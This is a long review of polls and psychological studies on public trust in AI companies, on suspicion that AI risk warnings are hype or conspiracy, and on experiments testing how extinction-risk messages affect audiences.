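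The 15% is a share of all respondents, including those who skipped a question or answered "don't know", so the other 85% includes people with no opinion as well as people who distrust the companies. Anthropic doesn't print the exact wording of the trust question, although wording can greatly affect the answers. The huge sample reduces the margin of sampling error to 0.6 points, but it can't correct for a leading question or for differences between people who join online panels and the wider public.

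### Most people want the companies to do more

Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online for Reuters, finishing on 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Some 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries to 73% of respondents, while 23% thought the opposite.

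Shortly before the poll, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk of extinction, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Someone who believed those calls would have good reason to worry that the companies hadn't done enough, without thinking that they had lied. So the 73% measures worry about the companies' performance, which overlaps with distrust but isn't the same.

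Other pollsters got similar results that autumn. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. People tended not to expect AI companies to manage AI responsibly alone and wanted companies and government to share the job. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center (2026) had found in June that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk.

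Americans don't have much faith in their government either. In June, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* reports that fewer than half trust information from government agencies on any subject. So some of the distrust of AI companies is probably distrust of large institutions in general.

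People who distrust both the government and AI companies can still want the government to oversee those companies, because outside controls can stand in for trust, as Mayer and colleagues noted. The most popular controls require little faith in any single institution. In Anthropic's survey, 47% chose legal liability for harm as one of the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, more than chose any other option. In a Gallup survey from September 2025, cited by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products.

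### What the wording does to the answers

Anthropic found that people trusted AI companies less than the federal government. The polling firm Morning Consult found the opposite. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, describes its survey of 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026, which included a question about whom people trusted to use AI responsibly. The share who trusted AI companies minus the share who didn't came to −14 points. Large technology companies scored −18, and the federal government came last of sixteen with −28. (People gave themselves +16.)

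The surveys were about six months apart and the two firms scored the answers differently, but the most likely reason for the reversal is that they asked different questions. A person can think that OpenAI knows better than a federal agency how to use AI, and still think that OpenAI should not decide how everyone else will live with it. Trusting a company to use AI well depends a lot on its ability, but letting it decide for other people also requires believing that it is benevolent and has the right to decide.

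Morning Consult also asks whether people trust particular brands to do the right thing, and the companies do better on this question. In March and April 2026, 32% of Americans trusted OpenAI a lot or some, and 23% did not trust it much or at all. The figures for Anthropic were 17% and 9%. But 44% had no opinion of OpenAI and 73% had none of Anthropic, so many people apparently have a view of "AI companies" in general but not of individual firms.

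Laughlin nevertheless calls AI one of the most distrusted industries that Morning Consult tracks, tenth out of 198, with tobacco first. The same report found that more Americans trust OpenAI than distrust it. Both findings can be correct, because the ranking ignores trust and compares only the share of people familiar with a brand who distrust it. That share is only about 32% even for tobacco brands.

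Pollsters also differ in whom they ask people to judge. Gallup's survey with Bentley University asks about "businesses", and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust them a lot or some to use AI responsibly. Those businesses include banks with chatbots and employers that use AI to sort job applications, so the answer isn't mainly about frontier developers. YouGov asked a more precise question in January 2025, when it polled 5,697 British adults on how favourable they felt towards "technology companies that create artificial intelligence (AI) models".

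Favourability is a measure of liking, though, and people can dislike a company without doubting its word. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies in autumn 2026. That puts them between the big technology companies, at 50%, and social media companies, at 64%. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

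People trust AI products much more than the companies that make them. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults, in which between 63% and 70% trusted a chatbot's information at least somewhat on subjects such as health, elections and the law. They trusted it more than newspapers and television. The participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service for research, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC, so the results probably overstate trust among the whole population. In the same month, YouGov found that only 18% of 1,287 UK adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, so people seem willing to accept a chatbot's answer about a legal matter but not to let it act for them.

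Most Americans also have little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US citizens, conducted between 31 March and 2 April, 64% said they trusted it not much or not at all, while 23% said a great deal or a fair amount. The question was about the technology, so the answers don't show whether people think companies such as OpenAI are honest.

| What people judged | Survey | Result |
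|---|---|---|
| AI companies, to make decisions about AI | Anthropic, US, late 2025 | 15% trust them |
| AI companies, to use AI responsibly | Laughlin, US, May 2026 | distrust exceeds trust by 14 points |
| Businesses, to use AI responsibly | Gallup, US, 2026 | 27% trust them a lot or some |
| OpenAI, to do the right thing | Laughlin, US, spring 2026 | trust exceeds distrust by 9 points |
| AI companies, favourable or unfavourable | Hale, Britain, autumn 2026 | 59% unfavourable |
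| Chatbots, to give accurate information | Enock and Margetts, UK, December 2025 | 63% to 70% trust them at least somewhat, on most subjects |

Poll results depend on the answers offered as well as the question. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. When Gallup asked about AI's effect on society, 39% said it does more harm than good. But Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, leaving 9% who saw more good than harm. Many of that 52% would presumably have picked a side if they'd had to.

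A criticism probably gets less agreement when a survey lists it among many others. Morning Consult showed people sixteen criticisms of American AI companies, and 31% agreed that the companies were generally moving too fast. That is less than half of the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast when this was the whole question. The polls were five months apart, and one asked about companies while the other asked about AI, but the more likely explanation for the gap is that people agree with only a few items on a long list and leave the rest. A figure from such a list is best compared with other figures from the same list.

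A single adverb in a survey question may affect the result. In spring 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", and 44% told Pew that they trusted it to regulate AI "effectively". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI from Stanford University, includes both figures. The samples and the answer options may account for some of the gap, but the two figures would give rather different pictures of American opinion if quoted separately.

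### Who trusts the companies

Trust in AI companies varies most with how much people use AI. In YouGov's British poll, 41% of daily users had a positive view of AI companies, while 76% of people who don't use AI had an unfavourable one. Anthropic found that the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution on its list more than other people did, including AI companies. But they were about as likely as everyone else to want the government involved (74% against 71%).

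People who like AI companies are more likely to try their products, so users' trust doesn't necessarily come from using them. The trend in America also doesn't fit very well with the idea that use builds trust. Laughlin reports that chatbot use rose from 31% of Americans in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Trust in the leading AI brands rose too at first, but began to fall after October 2025 while use kept growing.

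Trust also rises with income. In Morning Consult's May survey, Americans earning at least $100,000 trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly by a margin of 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 distrusted them by 22 points. One plausible reason is that people expect others to get the rewards of AI. King's College London found that 65% of the British public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

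Trust doesn't rise or fall steadily with age, and seems to be highest among people between about 30 and 45. Only 20% of Americans aged 18 to 29 trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup, and 41% don't trust them at all. Morning Consult found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, trusted AI brands by a margin of only 4 points, compared with 18 for millennials, the generation just above them, and 9 for baby boomers. People over 65 were among the most hostile to AI itself, and 48% of them had no trust in it at all, roughly double the rate among millennials. Familiarity doesn't explain this pattern, because young adults use AI more than their elders.

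Trust in AI companies differs modestly by party in the United States. In Gallup's survey, Republicans were the group most likely to trust businesses with AI, at 35% compared with 27% of all adults. In Morning Consult's brand scores, Democrats' trust margin fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to about 7 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. The parties are closer on AI regulation than on most issues. In Anthropic's survey, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved. CBS News found in September that opinions about AI didn't closely follow party or age.

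Differences between countries are much larger than all of these. Morning Consult measures trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and the share of people who trust it exceeds the share who don't by 80 percentage points in Nigeria and 73 in India, but by only 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Between April 2025 and April 2026, this margin fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia.

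Stanford HAI reports a similar pattern in an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, while the United States had the lowest, at 31%. The closest question about companies was whether people trusted that those using AI would protect their personal data, and 48% across all the countries did.

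Some of the gap between rich and poor countries may come from the samples. Online surveys in poorer countries reach city dwellers and graduates most easily, as Stanford HAI notes of a different survey in Nigeria, and these people are the most likely to use AI. That can't explain the wide gap between Singapore and Canada, though, since both are rich. The large international surveys mostly ask about trust in governments, products and firms that use AI, rather than in the developers themselves.

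### Is trust falling?

In the United States, trust fell between 2025 and 2026 on most measures. Gallup found that trust in businesses dropped from 31% to 27%. The share of Americans who told Morning Consult they did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose by 11 points in a year.

The trend is less clear over a longer period. Trust in businesses is still somewhat higher than Gallup found in 2023 and 2024. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. Our World in Data warns that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, because most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time.

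Young adults are the exception, and have become more negative about AI. Gallup found that the share of Americans under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026), the share of under-30s who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

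Smaller movements need more caution. Reuters reported in September 2026 that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question first appeared in March. A poll of 1,277 people has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, but that margin applies to a single figure. The difference between two polls has a larger one, because both polls can be off. For two independent random samples of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, with results $p_1$ and $p_2$, the 95% margin on the difference is

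$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If August's sample was also 1,277, the margin of error on the change is $1.96\sqrt{(0.36 \times 0.64 + 0.39 \times 0.61)/1277}$, or about 3.75 points. The measured rise was 3 points, so it could easily be noise, and the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of nearly 1 point to a rise of nearly 7.

The report of the September poll doesn't give August's sample size, and Ipsos's samples for Reuters vary a lot. Futurism describes one in 2025 with over 4,400 people. If August's sample was that large, the margin of error on the change shrinks to about 3.0 points, roughly the same as the reported rise. But the rise could still be within the margin, for two reasons. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which usually makes the true margin a bit wider than the formula gives. Both percentages are also rounded,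 so a reported rise of 3 points could be only a little over 2.

The same formula shows how large each year's sample must be for the other changes to exceed their margins of error. The rise Gallup found from 31% to 39% would require about 270 people, and a national survey normally has far more. The fall in young adults' trust in businesses, from 30% to 20%, would require about 140 young adults. The fall in trust among all adults, from 31% to 27%, would require nearly 1,000 people, and Gallup sensibly calls it slight.

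### Does the public think the danger is hype?

No population survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products. The closest to a question about honesty is Morning Consult's list of criticisms. In May 2026, 33% of Americans agreed that AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks". Only 13% agreed that the companies were upfront about their products' limitations and potential risks, and 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy.

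These answers are closer to accusing companies of concealment than of hype, but they don't amount to either accusation. A company can dismiss a well-known concern without hiding anything. The list also had no item saying that companies overstate the risks, so people who think so couldn't record that view. In June, CBS News asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI, but not why they warn about it. People saw reasons ranging from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers altogether.

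Most people see more than a little danger from AI, which is some indirect evidence that most don't think AI companies invented the danger. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report, between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report of the same poll, puts the United States, France, Britain and Canada at the upper end, with nearly two-thirds seeing at least a moderate risk.

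People who believe the strict form of the hype charge, that companies know their systems are harmless, are presumably among those who see little or no risk. That group also includes people who have never heard the charge and just aren't worried, so the strict form is very unlikely to be a majority view in any of the six countries. A milder suspicion could be much more common, because someone can see a moderate risk of extinction and still think companies exaggerate it.

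The level of fear also depends on the wording. In Morning Consult's list, only 20% of Americans agreed that AI companies' products posed a real risk of ending human civilisation. That gap is large even for a long list, and the alarming news between May and September probably explains some of it. But the gap still suggests that many people who choose "moderate risk" when a pollster raises the subject don't otherwise think much about extinction.

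BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports that, on an older Gallup question, 49% of Americans called AI just the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use, and 49% called it very different from earlier ones and a threat to humans and society. The question doesn't measure how many people think AI risk is hype, because people who think the warnings are a sales pitch would choose the first answer, and so would people who believe the warnings but expect engineers to fix the problem.

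Some people have evidently taken the warnings at face value. In September 2026 the pollster Opinium found that almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or cut down because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* puts the figure at about a third among people aged 18 to 34. People don't report their own habits very reliably, and some of them may use AI as much as before. But if even half of them are right, fear is a poor way to advertise a chatbot to ordinary customers, though investors may react differently.

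People also distrust AI companies for many reasons other than thinking they exaggerate the danger. A truck driver who expects to lose his job to a machine, for example, has reason to distrust the company that builds it, whatever he thinks of its warnings about extinction. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of the Americans worried about job loss, 56% about depending on AI for thinking, and 52% about misinformation. They worried more about people misusing AI than about AI going rogue. In Morning Consult's list, 33% said that AI companies collect and misuse personal data, and 31% said that they put profit before the public good.

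Pollsters could clear up much of this with a few extra questions. They could ask whether AI companies overstate, understate or fairly describe the danger, once for extinction and once for harms such as fraud and job loss. They could then ask those who answer "overstate" whether they think the companies believe their own warnings. Psychologists ask about plots more directly in their scales of conspiracy belief, but a national poll would also need this last question to separate people who merely discount a self-interested source from people who accuse it of lying.

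## Psychological studies of conspiracy beliefs about AI

Psychologists measure conspiracy beliefs by asking people how far they agree with certain statements. Some scales list particular theories, such as that a government staged a terrorist attack. Others measure conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by secret plots, with statements that name no event, such as that secret organisations have great influence on political decisions. One scale has only a single statement, that the official version of events "very often hides the truth", which people rate from 1 to 9 (Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues, 2023, *The Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale-5*).

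Agreement with a conspiracy statement can be hard to interpret, whether the statement is vague or specific. A vague claim about secret influence is truer in some countries than in others, and a person can agree with a specific claim for reasons unrelated to a plot. The preprint *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories Across Borders* criticizes existing scales of specific beliefs for contaminated content and weak validation. Contamination is a particular risk with AI, because a worried engineer and a conspiracy theorist may say many of the same things about it.

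### The AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale

Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, found no existing scale for conspiracy beliefs about AI, so they built one in Turkish. They wrote 49 statements, drawing on theories from social networks and earlier studies of people's worries about AI, and dropped five after experts in language and measurement reviewed them. In May and June 2024, 788 volunteers in Turkey, who found the online survey through internet forums, Facebook and WhatsApp, rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average age was 25, and about half were undergraduates.

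The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that the same people tend to agree or disagree with and treats each group as a sign of one underlying attitude, called a factor. Researchers have to decide for themselves what each attitude is. Lin and colleagues found five factors in the answers of 423 volunteers and dropped 14 statements that fitted none of them clearly or fitted more than one. The remaining 30 statements concern global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, arms rivalry and world peace, and personal relationships. The same five factors fitted the answers of the other 365 volunteers acceptably well.

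Scores on the new scale correlated at 0.51 with general conspiracist belief, measured by statements about such things as hidden evidence of alien contact. (A correlation is 0 when two scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly.) Scores also correlated at 0.65 with anxiety about AI replacing people's jobs, and at 0.38 with a sense that ordinary life is getting worse. Graduates averaged 3.75 on the new scale, compared with 3.51 for people with only a high-school education. Women scored slightly higher than men.

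### When worry counts as conspiracy belief

Lin and colleagues conclude that their scale is valid, but it correlates more strongly with fear about jobs than with general conspiracist belief, and a measure of conspiracy belief should do the reverse. Short questionnaires are less precise, which lowers correlations, but that probably can't explain the gap. Even if the five-statement questionnaire on general conspiracist belief had a reliability of only 0.7, where 1 is perfect, correcting both correlations for measurement error would raise them to about 0.62 for conspiracist belief and 0.71 for anxiety. Some of the overlap with anxiety was also built in, because one of the studies the researchers consulted when writing their statements introduced the anxiety questionnaire.

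The original pool includes the statement that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans. This forecast mentions no plotters or secret, so it isn't a conspiracy theory by Douglas and Sutton's definition. Alan Turing made much the same prediction in 1951. The main article identifies the 30 surviving statements only by codes such as GC5, so its tables don't show whether this forecast is among them.

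The expert review made at least one other statement less conspiratorial. In the original version, a handful of people would be the power behind a world order controlled by AI and would direct humanity in line with their own interests. The revised version kept the handful of people but dropped the part about their interests, which came closest to alleging a harmful plan. The remaining statement is a prediction about concentrated power, and plenty of people who have never suspected a plot would agree with it.

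If many of the surviving statements are like these two, the scale will count concern about risk as conspiracy belief. For example, a safety researcher might expect AI to spread disinformation, replace workers, fuel an arms race and damage relationships, but reject every claim about global control. If the statements in those four groups are mostly forecasts, as the names of the groups suggest, she might strongly agree with all 22 and strongly disagree with the eight about control. Her score would be 3.9, higher than the volunteers' average of about 3.7. Someone who believes that laboratories and donors invented the danger as part of a secret plan would disagree with nearly every statement and score close to the minimum of 1.

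The volunteers' scores fit this reading. Both sexes and every education level averaged above the midpoint of 3, so either most of these young Turkish volunteers believe in AI conspiracies or many of the statements don't require a conspiracy. Agreement was lowest for global control, the topic closest to a plot, and highest for personal relationships and the arms race. It is also odd that graduates scored higher, since Douglas lists low education among the usual correlates of conspiracy belief. Graduates may simply have heard more about AI's risks. But the difference was only about a third of a standard deviation, in a sample of volunteers, so it is weak evidence.

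The correlation of 0.51 with general conspiracist belief is still considerable, so the scale probably measures some belief in plots. Some of the anxiety may also result from that belief, since anyone who thinks a secret group is using AI to rule the world has reason to be anxious. But one total score can't separate people who suspect a plot from people who are just worried. Lin and colleagues suggest that governments could use the scale to identify people's tendencies and design programmes against the spread of conspiracy theories, but a programme based on the present scale might try to talk people out of a concern that many AI researchers share.

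### Autonomy and whose interests the AI serves

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, examined what makes people suspect a plot. Their four studies, with 1,897 participants, used statements alleging deliberate plots, for example that AI intentionally collects information to monitor and control humanity. In half of the statements the plotters were people, usually governments or corporations, and in the other half the plotter was AI itself. Answers to the two halves correlated at 0.78, so participants who suspected people of plotting tended to suspect AI as well.

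The first study surveyed 300 Americans. Conspiracy belief was higher among people who thought AI could operate without human help (a correlation of 0.32) and lower among those who thought AI's interests matched their own (−0.19), which the paper calls "interdependence". Belief was almost unrelated to how intelligent or transparent people thought AI was. On average, participants disagreed with the conspiracy statements, scoring 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

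The other three studies were experiments. Participants read about an imaginary product, either a shopping app that recommends goods or a chatbot for a bank. The descriptions varied in whether the product needed instructions or information from users, and in whether it aimed to serve users' interests or those of the developers or the bank. Participants then rated conspiracy statements about the product, such as that governments or corporations use it to collect personal information to control society. The table gives average belief on a scale from 1 to 7 and the approximate share of the variation in answers that each change in the description explains.

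| Experiment | From dependent on users to autonomous | From serving users to serving the company |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, US (400 people) | 2.83 to 3.74 (8.6%) | 2.97 to 3.61 (3.4%) |
| Bank chatbot, US (400 people) | 2.59 to 3.13 (3.2%) | 2.60 to 3.10 (2.7%) |
| Shopping app, US and China (797 people) | 2.73 to 3.43 (5.2%) | 2.70 to 3.45 (6.0%) |

The effects were small to medium, and no average reached the midpoint of 4. So the descriptions made people less sure that there was no plot, but didn't persuade the typical participant that there was one.

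Autonomy may not fully explain the results in the first column. Zhao and colleagues say that their descriptions conveyed the threat from autonomy through privacy, so participants may have reacted partly to the thought of an app watching them. The ratings give some support to this. The description of the autonomous chatbot raised both ratings of its autonomy and conspiracy belief by only half a point. In the last experiment, autonomy ratings rose by almost two points, but belief rose by only 0.7.

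The researchers expected perceived threat to society to explain the effects, and the results partly supported this. Threat accounted for part of the effect of autonomy with the shopping app but not with the chatbot, and for part of the effect of interests with the chatbot but not in the first shopping experiment. In the last experiment, it helped to explain both effects. The paper pools all four studies and reports that threat helps to explain both, but the pooled coefficients have the opposite signs from its hypotheses and from the separate studies, as would happen if the labels had been swapped. The experiments also didn't vary threat directly, so people may have felt threatened because they had come to suspect a plot.

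In the last experiment, the Americans held stronger conspiracy beliefs than the Chinese participants, and their greater concern about privacy statistically explained some of the difference. People in China may also be less willing to tell a survey that their government is plotting to control society. Zhao and colleagues had predicted that autonomy would matter more to Americans, but found no significant difference. Whose interests the app served explained about 14% of the variation in China but just over 1% in the United States, perhaps because many Americans already assume that a shopping app serves the company that owns it.

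Risk warnings tend to describe AI that acts without instructions and against people's interests, the two features that raised conspiracy belief in these experiments. When a frontier developer gives the warning, the audience also knows that the company profits from the system. Warnings about autonomous AI could therefore plausibly make some people more inclined to suspect that companies or governments are using AI to control them. But the participants read product descriptions, and a warning might affect people differently, especially if whoever gives it also says who can switch the system off.

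A warning that raised this kind of suspicion wouldn't necessarily make people think the danger is hype. To agree with the statements in these experiments, a person has to believe that AI is powerful enough to control society, whereas people who call the danger hype usually think AI is weaker than its makers claim. Stressing AI's autonomy could therefore make people more likely to suspect concealment and less likely to suspect hype, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

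Some of the extra suspicion may also be sensible. A person who learns that an app needs no instructions and serves its developers has more reason to think that a corporation is using it to collect personal information. Without further evidence, she would be wrong to conclude that the purpose is to control society. A true and important warning is worth giving even if it raises suspicion a little, but the people giving it might do well to explain whose interests the system serves and who is responsible for it.

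### Who would believe that the danger is invented?

Both instruments concern domination by AI or through AI, so neither can identify people who think that companies made up the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer. It surveyed AI experts on whether they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. But an expert can agree with this without suspecting deceit, if she thinks her colleagues exaggerate because of an honest mistake about how fast AI is improving.

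Other research gives some idea of who might call AI risk hype. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024) argue in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* that psychologists have mostly studied implausible theories, and so have confused belief in conspiracies with a readiness to believe poorly supported claims. They describe a German study that separated the two. The researchers invented several conspiracy theories and had one group of people rate their plausibility. One plausible theory was about a shadowy organisation that uses advanced AI to manipulate elections, and one implausible theory was about a government that stages a terrorist attack to stay in power.

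A second group then said which theories they agreed with. Those who believed the implausible ones did worse on a test of analytic thinking and were more impressed by profound-sounding nonsense. Belief in the plausible ones was unrelated to either measure. In a follow-up experiment, participants read several explanations of an event, one of which was a conspiracy, and received evidence for or against the conspiracy over three rounds. Those who believed the conspiracy tended to have a less rational thinking style only when the evidence pointed to another explanation.

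Conspiracy mentality correlated with belief in both plausible and implausible conspiracy theories, though somewhat more strongly with the implausible ones. It is also more common in corrupt countries. Imhoff and Bertlich think this is because statements about secret influence are more often true there, and they expect the link between conspiracy mentality and poor reasoning to weaken or reverse in such places. A general suspicion of powerful people can thus be partly a response to how they behave.

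If these results carry over to AI, different versions of the claim that AI risk is hype should attract different people. The claim that a company exaggerates for publicity seems plausible to many people and requires no conspiracy, so those who believe it probably reason about as well as everyone else. The claim that rival laboratories, donors and officials together invented the risk of extinction is much less plausible, so people who believe it should score higher on conspiracy mentality, and perhaps lower on tests of analytic thinking. But people who know little about AI may find this version more plausible because they don't realise how many independent researchers the plot would have to include.

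Conspiracy mentality is probably a weak predictor of whether a person accuses AI companies of inventing dangers or of hiding them, because someone who thinks that powerful groups lie all the time could believe either. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure conspiracy mentality, and they knew of only one earlier study that had related it to attitudes towards AI. A better scale would have separate statements for the forecast that AI will escape control, the charge that companies are hiding this, and the charge that companies know it is false. If belief in the two charges correlated with conspiracy mentality and belief in the forecast didn't, that would be good evidence that people who worry about AI and people who suspect a plot are mostly different groups.

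### What such beliefs lead to

Zhao and colleagues expect conspiracy beliefs about AI to reduce trust in the technology and willingness to accept it, but they measured neither. The evidence is better for other sciences. Douglas describes experiments in which people became less inclined to act against climate change after reading that it is a hoax, and less willing to vaccinate after reading anti-vaccine theories. Surveys find similar patterns. In the United States and South Africa, for example, people who believe that birth control is a plot to wipe out Africans and African Americans are more reluctant to use contraception.

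Surveys can't show whether a conspiracy belief came before the behavior associated with it. Douglas cites research in which belief in vaccine conspiracies predicted resistance to vaccination, but the decision not to vaccinate also predicted later belief, presumably because the theories helped to justify the decision. Similarly, someone who depends on AI at work and doesn't want to give it up could use the belief that AI risk is hype to justify continuing to use it.

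Some apparent consequences of conspiracy beliefs may also have little to do with conspiracies. People who believe many implausible conspiracy theories tend to show less support for democratic principles, but this relationship largely disappeared when Imhoff and Bertlich controlled for belief in implausible statements unrelated to conspiracies. A study that links the belief that AI risk is hype to opposition to AI safety laws would need a similar control, as well as a measure of how dangerous people think AI is.

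Conspiracy theories don't seem to make people feel safer, though people may hope they will. This seems to hold even for theories that say a danger is made up, which sound more comforting than most. Douglas reports that people who read the theory that climate change is a hoax felt more powerless and uncertain afterwards. Over time, stronger conspiracy beliefs tend to go with more uncertainty and less sense of control, or with no change. The one exception is a very small gain in how meaningful people find their lives.

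People's behavior also depends on which conspiracy theory they believe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who thought the virus was a hoax were less willing to follow government advice, while those who thought it was an engineered weapon were more likely to hoard and to prepare for their own safety. People who think AI companies invented the danger may likewise ignore safety advice, while those who think the companies are hiding it may distrust all official safety tests and rely on their own precautions.

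## Experiments on what warnings and corrections do to an audience

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and experiments can test part of this causal claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to see five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival, about its present harms, or about its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

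Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What people rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
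| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests a few results will look significant by luck, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Of the effects in the table, only the two rises for existential risks and the first study's rise in AI's capability of causing present harms were still significant. The last of these is the opposite of distraction. (When the third study asked about existential risks on a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was no longer significant after adjustment.)

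The only hint of distraction comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. The fall narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. But the third study repeated the question with more people and found a slight rise. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small enough to be chance.

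These results are good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction makes them worry less about bias or job losses. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful. The University of Zurich quotes her as saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* take attention away from present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how such talk affects funding or regulators' attention. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not to years of coverage.

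People can believe a warning without wanting to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Of the six themes tested, messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers, who want to mobilise the public over AI, think reminders of death make people defensive, so they minimise or reject the message. That explanation doesn't fit Hoes and Gilardi's results very well, because their readers took extinction more seriously after reading about it. People may find a threat to their own job more compelling than a threat to everyone, even if they believe in both.

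Long discussions might have larger effects than headlines. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. But the study had no control group, and people who attend such an event are probably unusually open to its message.

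### Does it matter who gives the warning?

An accusation of hype is aimed at the speaker, so the best test would give everyone the same warning about AI and vary only whether it came from a company chief, an independent scientist, an official, or an employee who had just resigned. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest experiments compare sources that have much less to gain.

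Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI's effect on energy use or no text. They varied whether the news was good or bad and whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points from a scientist and 30 from a journalist. Good news raised it by about 20 points from either source. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

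*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result with 1,601 people. Everyone assigned to a given policy proposal read the same argument for it, written by GPT-4o. Labels led some to think an expert AI model had written the argument and others to think a human expert had, but the labels made no difference to how much it persuaded them.

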